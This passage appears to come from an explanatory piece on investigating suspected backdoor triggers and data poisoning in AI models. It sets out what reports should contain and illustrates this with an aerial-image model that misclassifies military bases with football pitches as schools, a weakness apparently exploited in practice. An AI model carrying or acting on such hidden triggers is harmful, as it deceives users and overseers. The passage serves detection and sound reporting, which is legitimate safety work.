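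| Somebody planted the trigger | Training records, file histories or testimony show deliberate changes to the data, procedure or weights |

For the trigger itself, investigators should report the exact model version, where it ran and how they found the pattern. They should also give separate counts of errors and refusals with and without the pattern, and the number of other patterns they tried. For DeepSeek-R1, that would mean publishing the tasks and the rates for all 121 instructions, including those that made no difference. If the effect is only a change in average quality, they should call it that instead of a backdoor.

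Evidence about a trigger's origin usually has to come from outside the model. If the developer retrains the model several times on a trusted copy of the data and the trigger never appears, something probably went wrong in the original training, but it could still have an accidental cause, such as a faulty import script. Until somebody finds evidence of a deliberate change, a report on the trigger should describe its origin as unknown. The report can give a probability of poisoning if it also states the prior and the false-positive rate used to calculate it.

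For the aerial photographs, such a report might state that the model labelled 180 of 200 test pictures of bases with football pitches as schools, but only 10 of 200 after an editor removed the pitches. It might add that somebody was probably exploiting the weakness, because five bases built pitches soon after the model's release and nobody plays on them. Who or what caused the model to associate pitches with schools would remain unknown, unless the training archive turned out to contain pictures of military bases that somebody had deliberately relabelled.
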